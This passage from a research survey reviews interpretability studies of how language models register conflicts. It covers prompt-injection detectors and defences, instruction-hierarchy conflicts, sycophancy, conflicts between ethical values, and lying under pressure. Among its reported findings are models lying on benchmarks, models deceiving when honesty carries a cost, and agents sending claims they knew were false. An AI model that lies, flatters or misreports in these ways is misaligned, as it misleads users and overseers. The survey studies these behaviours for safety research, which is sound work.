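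| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield and the J-lens detect failed attacks better than successful ones in both models, while the other three detectors do better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the J-lens measure whether the model recognises an attack, while Attention Tracker measures whether the injected text is influencing the response.

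That reading fits the table, but successful and failed attacks also differ in wording. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks (53 on Qwen and 234 on Gemma) with versions that ended in an added directive and succeeded. On Gemma, the replacements make up 41% of the successful attacks and none of the failed ones, so a detector that responds to the added text could appear to track success. On Qwen, they make up only 7% of the successful attacks, so the Qwen results are better evidence.

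Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, avoided comparing detectors that read different things. They used a single set of features, which measure for each attention head how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the untrusted text:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the head's total attention to each, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the instruction, 10% to the untrusted text and the rest to formatting has $\rho = 0.75$. The probe for the presence of an injection and the probe for obedience to it both take these numbers as input and differ only in their labels and training examples. The obedience probe predicted whether the model would obey much better, so the attention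 pattern contains information about obedience that a probe trained to detect injections doesn't capture.

### Why detection may not lead to obedience

One explanation is that a model compares the instructions only when something prompts it to. This fits the French experiment, where a direct question brought out a conflict that Gemma's responses ignored. It also fits Bogdan and Lindsey's work, where the model compared neighbouring characters after the prompt had asked about opposite traits. It can't fully explain the results for injected instructions, because Dong's probes found the exposure signal without any such question. But the exposure signal doesn't require a comparison, so this explanation could still hold for ordinary conflicts between a system prompt and a user.

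The model may instead detect the conflict while other features determine which instruction it follows. The French request is the last thing Gemma reads, while the rule about English is eight turns back. If Gemma tends to follow the most recent request, its compliance with the English rule would fall with distance however well it detected the conflict. The results for Attention Tracker and BASIS fit this explanation, since both measure where the model's attention goes, but neither team intervened on attention to see whether the model's choice changed.

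The model may also use the conflict signal, but too weakly. The attacks that succeeded despite a warning and the cases where Qwen3-8B recognised the risk and carried on are consistent with this. If so, strengthening the signal should improve obedience. Dong and colleagues tried something similar in text. Whenever their probe detected exposure, they started the model's reasoning with a short warning against injected instructions. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. This shows that a defence can act on the signal, but the warning itself also steers the model away from the injection, so it may have worked without strengthening anything the model already represented.

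Kariyappa and Suh's monitors can't separate these explanations either, because they make the model compare the instructions and also add the result to its context as text. It could help to train a presence probe on conflicting and compatible system–user pairs, with no question about conflicts in the prompt, and apply it to the French conversations. If the probe detected the conflict after eight turns, when Gemma never complied, then Gemma was registering the conflict without being asked. If the probe worked only when the prompt included the question, the comparison probably depends on the question.

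An intervention that raises compliance may not have improved detection at all. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied a similar problem with refusals. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different kinds of system prompt, and recorded the rate $H$ of refusing unsafe requests and the rate $F$ of refusing safe ones. Signal detection theory turns these into two numbers,

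$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. The kind of system prompt had a much larger effect on $c$ than on $d'$. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average $c$ of 0.302, compared with 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. If $d'$ is 2.4 in both cases, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

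A reminder about the instruction hierarchy could work the same way. It might make a model defer to the system prompt more readily in every case, including when the user's request is compatible with it. Scores on conflicting prompts would rise, while responses would get worse only on compatible ones. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused more harmless requests after Wallace and colleagues trained it on the hierarchy.

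## Honesty against helpfulness

When honesty conflicts with helpfulness, the context often contains only one side of the conflict, unlike when a system prompt demands English and a user asks for French. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and wants the model to agree, the model has to recall from memory that the capital is Canberra. The model could have a source signal for the user's demand, but not for the recalled fact, which has no sender.

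Suppose a researcher shows a model true and false statements and tells it which answer to give, whatever the facts.

| Instruction | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Always answer True" | no conflict | conflict |
| "Always answer False" | conflict | no conflict |

Let $t$ be $+1$ if a statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and let $r$ be $+1$ if the instruction demands the answer "true" and $-1$ if it demands "false". Honesty and obedience conflict exactly when $tr = -1$. A model that stores $t$ and $r$ separately has enough information to lie or tell the truth, but it has no presence signal, for the same reason as the model that stored the requests for JSON and prose separately. A probe would be evidence of a presence signal if it separated the two conflict cells from the other two, and of an outcome signal if it predicted, within the conflict cells, whether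 the answer will follow the facts or the instruction.

### How often models lie under pressure

A false answer is a lie only if the model had the right answer available. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each has a factual claim, a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the claim. The model lies if its response under pressure contradicts the answer it gives consistently to the neutral questions. A model that is sincerely mistaken or evades the question therefore doesn't count as lying.

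Among ten of the 30 models tested, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to know more facts (rank correlation 0.87) but also to lie more often (0.60).

MASK measures none of the three signals, since it uses only the models' responses. It does show that a model that lies can usually give the true answer in another setting. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier responses, using a follow-up question that took it out of its role. Its reports of having lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. But the model processes the conversation again to answer the follow-up and may retrieve the truth then, so these reports don't show that the truth was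 in its activations while it wrote the lie.

Asking a model to be honest helps somewhat. An added instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points on Llama-2-7B and 8.8 on Llama-2-13B. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to move their activations towards those produced by an honest prompt, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. *Trilemma* (2026) gave agents a confidentiality rule that conflicted with honesty, and found that adding a paragraph asking for honesty did not resolve the conflict. In its main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged that a claim was false and sent it anyway. According to a judge's reading of their reasoning, 18 of them first argued themselves out of their doubt, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. If so, a probe that detected the truth early in the reasoning might not detect it by the time the agent sent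 the message.

### When the instruction is to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined whether the truth of a statement can be read from a model's activations when the model has been told to lie. They showed models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for "True" or "False" under three prompts. The honest prompt told the model to assess the statement correctly, the neutral prompt just asked for an assessment, and the deceptive prompt called the model dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly.

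On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the facts 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 98% and 16%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these two models must work out the truth in order to avoid it so consistently. Under the deceptive prompt, Mistral-7B still agreed with the facts 92% of the time, and the other four models did so between 49% and 79% of the time. These results don't support the claim by Long and colleagues that all the models they tested readily reversed their answers.

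The team trained linear probes on the activations of the two models that did lie consistently, Llama and Gemma. They trained a separate probe for each prompt and layer, using the last token before the answer to predict the answer the model had been told to give. The probes predicted this answer well under all three prompts, with performance peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the models preserve the truth and that later layers switch the answer, though they note that the probes can't prove this.

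Let $m$ be $+1$ under the honest prompt and $-1$ under the deceptive one, so the instructed answer is $mt$. Because $m$ is constant within a prompt, a probe for the instructed answer is also a probe for the truth, with its sign reversed in the deceptive case. The truth is therefore decodable from those layers, but the probes don't show whether the model represents $t$ itself or only $mt$, which under the deceptive prompt is the lie it is about to tell.

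Long and colleagues argue for the first reading on the grounds that a single mid-layer boundary predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. If one boundary worked for every prompt, it would be tracking $mt$, because the truth is the opposite of the instructed answer in the deceptive case. Training a probe on honest prompts and testing it on deceptive ones would distinguish the two readings. If the probe still classified statements by whether they were true, the model would be representing the truth separately from its answer, whereas if the probe labeled true statements false and false ones true, it would be reading the answer.

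The study also compared average sparse autoencoder features under each pair of prompts to find which layers change most. Features under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 of Llama and were furthest apart at layer 16 (layer 21 in Gemma). Some individual features reversed, such as one at layer 16 of Llama that was active almost only under the honest prompt and one at layer 32 that responded mainly to the deceptive prompt.

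That shift may just represent the instruction. Only the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Honesty and obedience also conflict for every statement under that prompt and for none under the honest prompt, so a feature that responds to the wording would look the same as one that signals a conflict. The instruction "always answer True" avoids this problem because its wording is constant and only the false statements create a conflict.

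The probes for the instructed answer come closest to an outcome signal, but they don't predict whether the model will obey the instruction to lie. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama still correctly answered 32% of negated statements (such as "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan"), so a probe could have been trained to tell these cases from the ones where it lied.

### When the user is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user appears to believe or want, even when the user is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it in seven open models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style benchmark and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong. The models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.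 Random guessing among the four options would match it 25% of the time.

These rates cover every question, including those the model would have got wrong without the user's opinion. On those questions the model is not abandoning a correct answer, and deferring to the user may be sensible. MASK's pressure prompts avoid this problem by leaving out anything that might count as new evidence.

To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues converted each layer's activations into scores for the four options, as if the model had stopped there. They rescaled the score $l_x$ of option $x$ to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest of the four scores, $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$:

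$$\frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in layers 1 to 10. From about layer 16, the model's preferences diverged depending on whether the prompt included the user's opinion, and the model came to prefer the correct answer if it did not. If the prompt did include the opinion, the user's answer moved ahead at about layer 19, and the model never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

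The rescaling hides how large a preference is. Scores of 2, 6, 5 and 2 become 0, 1, 0.75 and 0, and so do scores of 2.00, 2.04, 2.03 and 2.00. Wang and colleagues also compared the full next-word predictions with and without the opinion. The two sets of predictions hardly differed until the last layers, and the difference peaked around layer 23.

The result is good evidence about when the model starts to favor the user's answer, so it is a signal of the outcome. It is weak evidence about whether the model still encodes the correct answer, because the method detects only what would affect the next word if the model stopped at that layer. It would miss a representation of the correct answer along some other direction.

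Wang and colleagues also tested something close to a source signal, by having the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. The claimed expertise changed a model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 points, and activations for the three kinds of user largely overlapped. Groups of activations can overlap heavily and still be separable by a linear probe, so the overlap doesn't establish their conclusion that models don't encode the user's expertise. In their social experiments, Geng's team also found models that respond to the status of a source.

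Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is a conflict between principles. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often adopt a claim whether or not it comes from the user. When a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contradicting claim from an apparently reliable source, the models sided with the source more often. On this account, sycophancy is largely a knowledge conflict between context and memory, and has less to do with pleasing the user than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" induced more agreement than "They believe", which suggests that it still matters whether the belief is the user's. But the two opinions also differ in how relevant they seem to the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tendency to please the user.

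*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model registers a user's mistake. In each of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement in isolation and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%.

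The rise in sycophancy suggests that the heads normally make the model less likely to agree with a false claim, provided that silencing the same number of other heads has no similar effect. The unchanged accuracy implies that the model stores its factual knowledge elsewhere. Pandey concludes that these models detect the error even when they agree with the false claim.

The heads seem to carry a signal that the user's claim disagrees with the model's memory. This signal indicates a knowledge conflict, but it isn't enough to show a conflict between honesty and helpfulness, because it also appears for an isolated statement that nobody wants the model to endorse. A signal specific to the conflict between honesty and helpfulness would have to be weaker when the user doesn't care about the answer.

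A model's error signal does not determine whether it is sycophantic. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 cut sycophancy tenfold, but the shared attention heads remained. Pandey also trained two models directly against sycophancy. This reduced it by 46% to 93%, and probes for the error signal transferred between settings as well as before. Both results suggest that training changed how the models use the signal more than whether they have it.

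Probes can predict how far a model will give way as it reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) recorded the activations of reasoning models at the end of each sentence and trained regressors to predict

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's wrong answer})}.$$

This is an outcome signal, and how much it adds to the visible text depends on the model. In a related test, probes did 15.2% better than text-only classifiers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text-only classifiers did 8.7% better on Falcon-H1R. For Falcon, the text may already contain most of what the probe could find.

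### When honesty has a price

In the sycophancy experiments, a model that disagrees loses at most the user's approval. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cost to honesty. In one scenario from its DoubleBind dataset, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The model has to recommend either crediting the teammate or accepting the praise, and honesty will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The paper also adds similar costs to scenarios from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas.

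Yuan and colleagues had models choose either immediately or after reasoning, for a set number of sentences (from 1 to 64) or as long as they liked. Models that chose immediately favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made honesty more likely across the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models tested, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with studies of people, who tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

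The written reasoning didn't fully explain the model's choice between honesty and deception. Yuan and colleagues took reasoning traces from Gemma-3-27B, cut them off before they revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini was right about 97% of the time on traces that led to honesty and 53% on traces that led to deception. Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as chance, but Gemini labelled only about 3% of the honest traces as deceptive. In their sample, which had equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces, a prediction of deception would have been right about 95% of the time. Gemini could therefore predict about half of the deceptive decisions from the traces, but not the rest.

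Yuan and colleagues propose that deception is metastable, meaning that small disturbances easily turn a deceptive answer into an honest one. Rewording the scenario, resampling the reasoning and adding random noise to the activations each reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. As a model reasons, it moves through its activation space and is more likely to end up in the honest region, which is larger and more stable.

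The higher reversal rate for deceptive answers could also arise because honest answers are more common. If every scenario had an 80% chance of an honest answer, a second sample would reverse 80% of the deceptive answers and 20% of the honest ones, regardless of the geometry. Raising the cost of honesty until a model usually recommends deception would test this. If deceptive answers still reversed more often than honest ones, the base rate couldn't be the reason.

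Paths between activations give better evidence for the geometric account. Yuan and colleagues took two reasoning traces that led to the same kind of answer and moved in small steps from the last-layer activations of one to those of the other, checking whether the model's probability for its answer stayed above 0.5. In Gemma-3-12B it did so on all 192 paths between honest answers but on only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones, as if deceptive answers came from separate regions. In Qwen3-4B it stayed above 0.5 on every path of both kinds. When they added strong noise, it did so on 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths, a difference that could easily be chance.

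This experiment measures something closest to an outcome signal, read after all the reasoning and just before the answer. It does not test for the presence of a conflict. DoubleBind would suit such a test because it repeats the same scenario with different sums of money at stake. A researcher could keep only the prompts on which a model gives the same answer, and look for a direction that tracks the cost of honesty among them. The model might also be tracking the size of the number, so a control would mention the same sum where it is irrelevant to the choice.

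### Predicting which principle gives way

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) predicted the outcome of such conflicts before the response began. They wrote requests that set one value against another and added a system prompt rule that gave one value priority, then reversed the rule while keeping the request the same. A separate model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each response preserved each value. A response counted as violating the rule if it preserved the lower-priority value more.

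In three sizes of Qwen2.5, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted violations with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier using word counts from the request and the rule reached 0.68 to 0.70, and a baseline given only the direction of the rule reached 0.69 to 0.72. Probes trained on prompts with a rule also worked on requests without one, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for the word-count classifier.

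These figures are averages over three conflicts (honesty against helpfulness, harmlessness against helpfulness, and privacy against autonomy), so the figure for honesty against helpfulness could be higher or lower. Counting words is also a weak way to interpret a request, and a language model given the same text might narrow the gap.

Che and Wu's study is a clear attempt to find a signal that predicts which principle wins, and it includes a baseline of a kind that many studies of instruction conflicts lack. It doesn't test whether the model represents the conflict itself, because Che and Wu tell the probe which two values are at stake. The probe could still work on a model with no such representation, for instance by detecting whether the model is about to refuse. They checked this for one model and found that removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal. *Probing Ethical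 Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models represent the conflict, with separate probes for two moral theories and a score for how far they disagree.

Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B by setting the projection of its activations onto a direction at layer 12. Across eight pairs of values, pushing towards one value rather than the other moved the judged balance between them by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions. They built each direction from other pairs of values, without labels from the pair they were steering, so it is less likely to reflect only a habit peculiar to one set of requests.

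### Whether honesty and helpfulness share attention heads

Two principles might conflict because a model uses the same components for both, but in opposite directions. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for this in six open models. They trained linear probes on each attention head's output at the last token of a question and its answer. For honesty, the probes separated true from false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For harmlessness and helpfulness, they separated good from bad responses in two other datasets. For each value, the researchers called the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes its value heads.

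These sets overlap heavily. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each set contains about 153. Two random sets of that size would share about 23 heads, but the honesty and helpfulness sets share 89. This contradicts an assumption in the team's theoretical argument for steering several values at once, that only a small subset of heads serves more than one value. Silencing the heads for any one of the three values also affected the other two.

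Within the shared heads, the team measured the angle between the directions for each pair of values. The direction for a value is the difference between a head's average output on good and bad examples. An angle of 90 degrees means moving along one direction doesn't move the output along the other, and an angle well above 90 means the two directions oppose each other.

| Model | Helpfulness and honesty | Harmlessness and honesty | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
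|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5° | 93.8° | 63.8° |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.1° | 94.4° | 65.9° |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.8° | 87.2° | 71.7° |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0° | 88.6° | 69.1° |

By these averages, the most nearly perpendicular pair is harmlessness and honesty, not helpfulness and honesty as the paper's main text states. Helpfulness and honesty are slightly aligned in all four models, so the averages over the shared heads are no evidence that a model must become less honest to become more helpful.

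The two principles can still conflict. In the single case of the wedding speech, honesty and kindness favour different responses, whatever the angle between their directions across thousands of unrelated examples. Ma, Jiang and colleagues probed each value on its own dataset and included no requests that set one against another, so they measured none of the three signals. Their honesty probe also learned to recognise false answers, which could come from a mistaken model as easily as from a dishonest one.

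Silencing the heads had a larger effect than steering them. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the honesty heads cut the share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while silencing the same number of random heads cut it to 41%. Strengthening all the value heads at once changed most scores by only a few points. With 200 questions per test, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of those changes are too small to interpret. On one dataset, Llama's harmlessness score rose from 46% to 50%, its honesty stayed at 60%, and its helpfulness fell from 62% to 58%. That could be a real trade-off, but differences of that size would often occur by chance.

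## Conflicts between values and between ethical frameworks

In some dilemmas, two moral considerations favour different acts and nobody has the authority to settle the conflict. If a lie would save a life, for example, Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, favours telling the truth, while act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces, favours lying. A model can often settle a conflict between honesty and helpfulness by deciding how far to go along with the user, but it can't do that here because neither side is a user's request.

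Researchers have looked for presence and outcome signals in such dilemmas, mostly in separate studies.

### Probes for five ethical frameworks

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* used scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark with a separate set of scenarios for each of five frameworks. For each framework the team trained logistic-regression probes on the last token of the prompt, in six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to answer a different question:

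| Framework | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|
| Deontology | given this excuse, should the scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | which of two scenarios is preferable? |
| Virtue | does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | is this morally acceptable? |

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe's accuracy on the ethical framework it was trained on reached about 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. The team then tested each probe on the other four frameworks, at a layer 65% of the way through the model. Transfer was uneven, with deontology probes classifying virtue scenarios with 67% accuracy and commonsense probes scoring 51% on justice, about chance. The team takes this as evidence that models don't represent ethics along a single good–bad dimension.

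Uneven transfer is weak evidence that a model represents ethical frameworks separately, because the questions differ so much. In the utilitarian prompts, the label records whether the more pleasant scenario is option A or option B, and the order is random. A model with a single good–bad dimension could rate both scenarios correctly, but there would still be no reason to expect a probe that had learned "this is acceptable" to pick the right position.

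### The conflict score

To measure conflict, the team ran the deontology and utilitarianism probes on the same scenario, at 90% of the model's depth. Let $p_d$ and $p_u$ be the probabilities that the two probes assign to their positive label. A probe's confidence is its distance from a coin-flip, $c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$, and the conflict score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u).$$

Suppose $p_d = 0.9$ and $p_u = 0.2$. The confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so $C = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. If the utilitarian probe were nearly undecided, at $p_u = 0.45$, its confidence would be 0.1 and the score would drop to 0.045. However, the score can be higher when the probes agree than when they disagree. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 both favour the positive label but score 0.10, more than the 0.045 for 0.9 and 0.45, which favour opposite labels.

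The team predicted that models would answer less consistently when the score was high. They sampled scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, generated ten responses to each at temperature 1.2 (which makes word choice more random than the model's own probabilities would), and computed the entropy of the choices,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of responses that made choice $i$. Ten identical choices give 0, a 7–3 split gives 0.88, and a 5–5 split gives 1.

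| Model | Scenarios | Correlation of score with entropy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

High-conflict scenarios produced more varied choices in all three models, but the score accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy, and sampling only from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The team kept only scenarios with readable choices, which removed 138 of the 200 for Mistral and Llama. That is hard to reconcile with its report that fewer than 5% of responses lacked a readable choice.

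Further checks that the team ran after submitting the paper weakened its findings. When the researchers reworded scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions before and after correlated only weakly, so the probes depend partly on wording typical of the benchmark. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The researchers also had not controlled for difficulty. An ambiguous scenario could confuse both probes and, independently, make the model's choices vary, which would produce the reported correlation without any conflict between frameworks.

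### Why two disagreeing probes are not a conflict signal

The researchers compute the conflict score, but the model may never compute anything like it. The model could store a deontological verdict and a utilitarian one without comparing them, like the earlier model that stored requests for JSON and prose but had no presence signal.

It isn't clear that the two probes' outputs conflict. The utilitarian probe predicts which of two scenarios is more pleasant, but a deontology prompt contains one scenario and one excuse. An output of 0.2 means that the second scenario is more pleasant, and here there is no second scenario. Subtracting that number from the deontology probe's output therefore doesn't measure a disagreement over what to do. The team also found that probes stay confident on frameworks they weren't trained on, even when they are wrong, so a large difference may just mean that one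 probe is unreliable on that prompt.

A better test would reuse the four-way design from the JSON example. In each scenario, a rule would permit or forbid an act, and the act would do good or harm. A single probe would have to distinguish the two combinations in which the rule and the consequences conflict from the two in which they agree, on wording that wasn't in its training data.

### Whether the frameworks are separate inside the model

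The score also assumes that a model represents the two frameworks separately. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026), whose first author also led the framework-probe study, gives reason to doubt this. Xu and Sun recorded the activations of three open models when an instruction asked for Kantian reasoning, utilitarian reasoning, or just a decision with reasons. They used the differences to compute a steering vector for each framework. Another model then scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework.

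Instructions worked well. They moved the requested framework's score relative to the other's by between three quarters of a point and a full point. The vectors moved both scores together, and in the main experiment the advantage of a framework's own vector over its rival's was always below a twelfth of a point. Xu and Sun explain this by splitting the two vectors into a shared part $s$ and a specific part $d$:

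$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d.$$

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.875 are 29 degrees apart. Half their difference, $d$, has length 0.25 and accounts for about 6% of each vector's squared length. The measured shares were 5% to 8%. Most of the rest of each vector resembles a general request to apply an ethical framework. Vectors built the same way did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the method can work. Steering along $d$ alone, at higher strength, recovered 25% to 40% of the instructions' effect before the text got worse.

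The models can tell the frameworks apart when told which to use, but a vector labelled "Kantian" mostly represents ethics in general. Xu and Sun warn that a probe built for one disposition can similarly respond to related ones.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found even broader sharing. In 14 open models, they located the ten attention heads that most affected moral verdicts, then tested those heads on 227 pairs of short phrases, including pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the others (a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't). Removing these heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1%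 to 3%.

The models correctly named the standard at stake for 81% to 92% of prompts. But removing the direction that carried this information weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. If the same attention heads process theft and rudeness, they probably process duty and welfare too, and a dilemma might then appear as two influences on one verdict rather than as two separate verdicts. This is a guess, because each pair varied only one standard and none was a dilemma.

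*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports more separate structure in three models, where one direction tracked whether a question mentioned a rule or asked about outcomes, and a nearly independent direction tracked whether the right verdict was permissive. But on 32 newly written questions, the probe for the question's framing got 19 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A hand-made keyword detector got 24 right.

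Shi also wrote ten scenarios in which the rule-framed and consequence-framed questions have opposite correct answers. Steering along the framing direction raised accuracy on the rule-framed versions from 4 out of 10 to 7 and left the consequence-framed versions at 8. But each question specifies which consideration counts, so the model doesn't have to choose between the two. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect on judgments, so Shi doesn't claim that the models need them.

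### Twelve conflicts from Schwartz's theory of values

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took the conflicts in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values on opposite sides. One axis sets power and achievement against universalism and benevolence, which gives four pairs. The other sets self-direction, stimulation and hedonism against security, conformity and tradition, which would give nine. The team dropped hedonism against security because hedonism's main tensions are with conformity and tradition, leaving twelve pairs in all.

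Each pair of values has a public, a professional and a personal scenario. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, so security conflicts with self-direction. GPT-4o turned the 36 scenario templates into 1,440 questions, which ten models answered. GPT-4o then rated how well each response matched a given value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The ten models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so they are stronger than most of the models in activation studies.

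| What the team changed | What happened to the values expressed |
|---|---|
| Concrete conflicts in place of a standard values questionnaire | Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models; power and conformity fell in nine |
| Told the model to argue for or against a side | The value rose or fell as requested in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value |
| Told the model to live by a single value | That value ranked first in all 20 tests, on two models |
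| Demanded an immediate, binding choice | Security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models |
| Invited criticism of a value | All ten models still declined to condemn self-direction and universalism |

Without such prompting, GPT-5.2 expressed security most and Qwen3-Max expressed universalism most. However, a ranking of all ten values compares some that never competed, since none of the twelve pairs sets power against security. The ratings also measure how strongly a response expresses a value and don't directly record which value the response favored, so one that balances surveillance against privacy could score well on both.

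None of this evidence comes from activations. Zhang and colleagues call their account "strictly behavioral" and leave the mechanism to future work. Their design would suit a probing study because the circle of values provides the missing controls, which are matched scenarios involving two neighbouring values. A probe for the presence of conflict should separate these from scenarios that set opposite values against each other.

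Two other studies have looked for Schwartz's circle in activations, with partly different results. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that steering vectors for compatible values point in similar directions, while those for opposed values have low or negative cosine similarity. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that related values cluster, but that some opposed values also have similar directions, including security and self-direction, the two that conflict in the surveillance scenario. As with honesty and helpfulness, the similarity between directions can't show whether a model detects a conflict in a particular dilemma.

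### Predicting the choice before the answer

Che and Wu come closest to predicting a model's choice in a dilemma. Their probes on the last prompt token beat a word-count classifier at predicting which of two values a response would sacrifice. The requests read like ordinary messages. For example, one asks how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight, which puts harmlessness in conflict with helpfulness.

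Activations outperform the text classifier most before the response exists. On Qwen2.5-7B, with a one-sentence priority rule in the system prompt, the AUROC at the end of the prompt was 0.86 for activations and 0.69 for text. Once both could use the full response, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.86. As expected for a signal of the outcome, the gap narrows once the choice is visible in the text.

Che and Wu also tested whether different conflicts share one signal. They gave each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$ on a common axis $a$, so that the predicted balance between values $i$ and $j$ is

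$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,(a \cdot h).$$

Suppose training on other conflicts gives harmlessness 0.5, privacy 0.3 and helpfulness $-0.6$. The formula then uses the gap of 0.2 between harmlessness and privacy to predict the outcome when they conflict, even though the training data contained no such conflict. Across five models, the average AUROC for held-out pairs of values ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. These predictions used activations from the whole response, so they were made after the model had chosen between the values.

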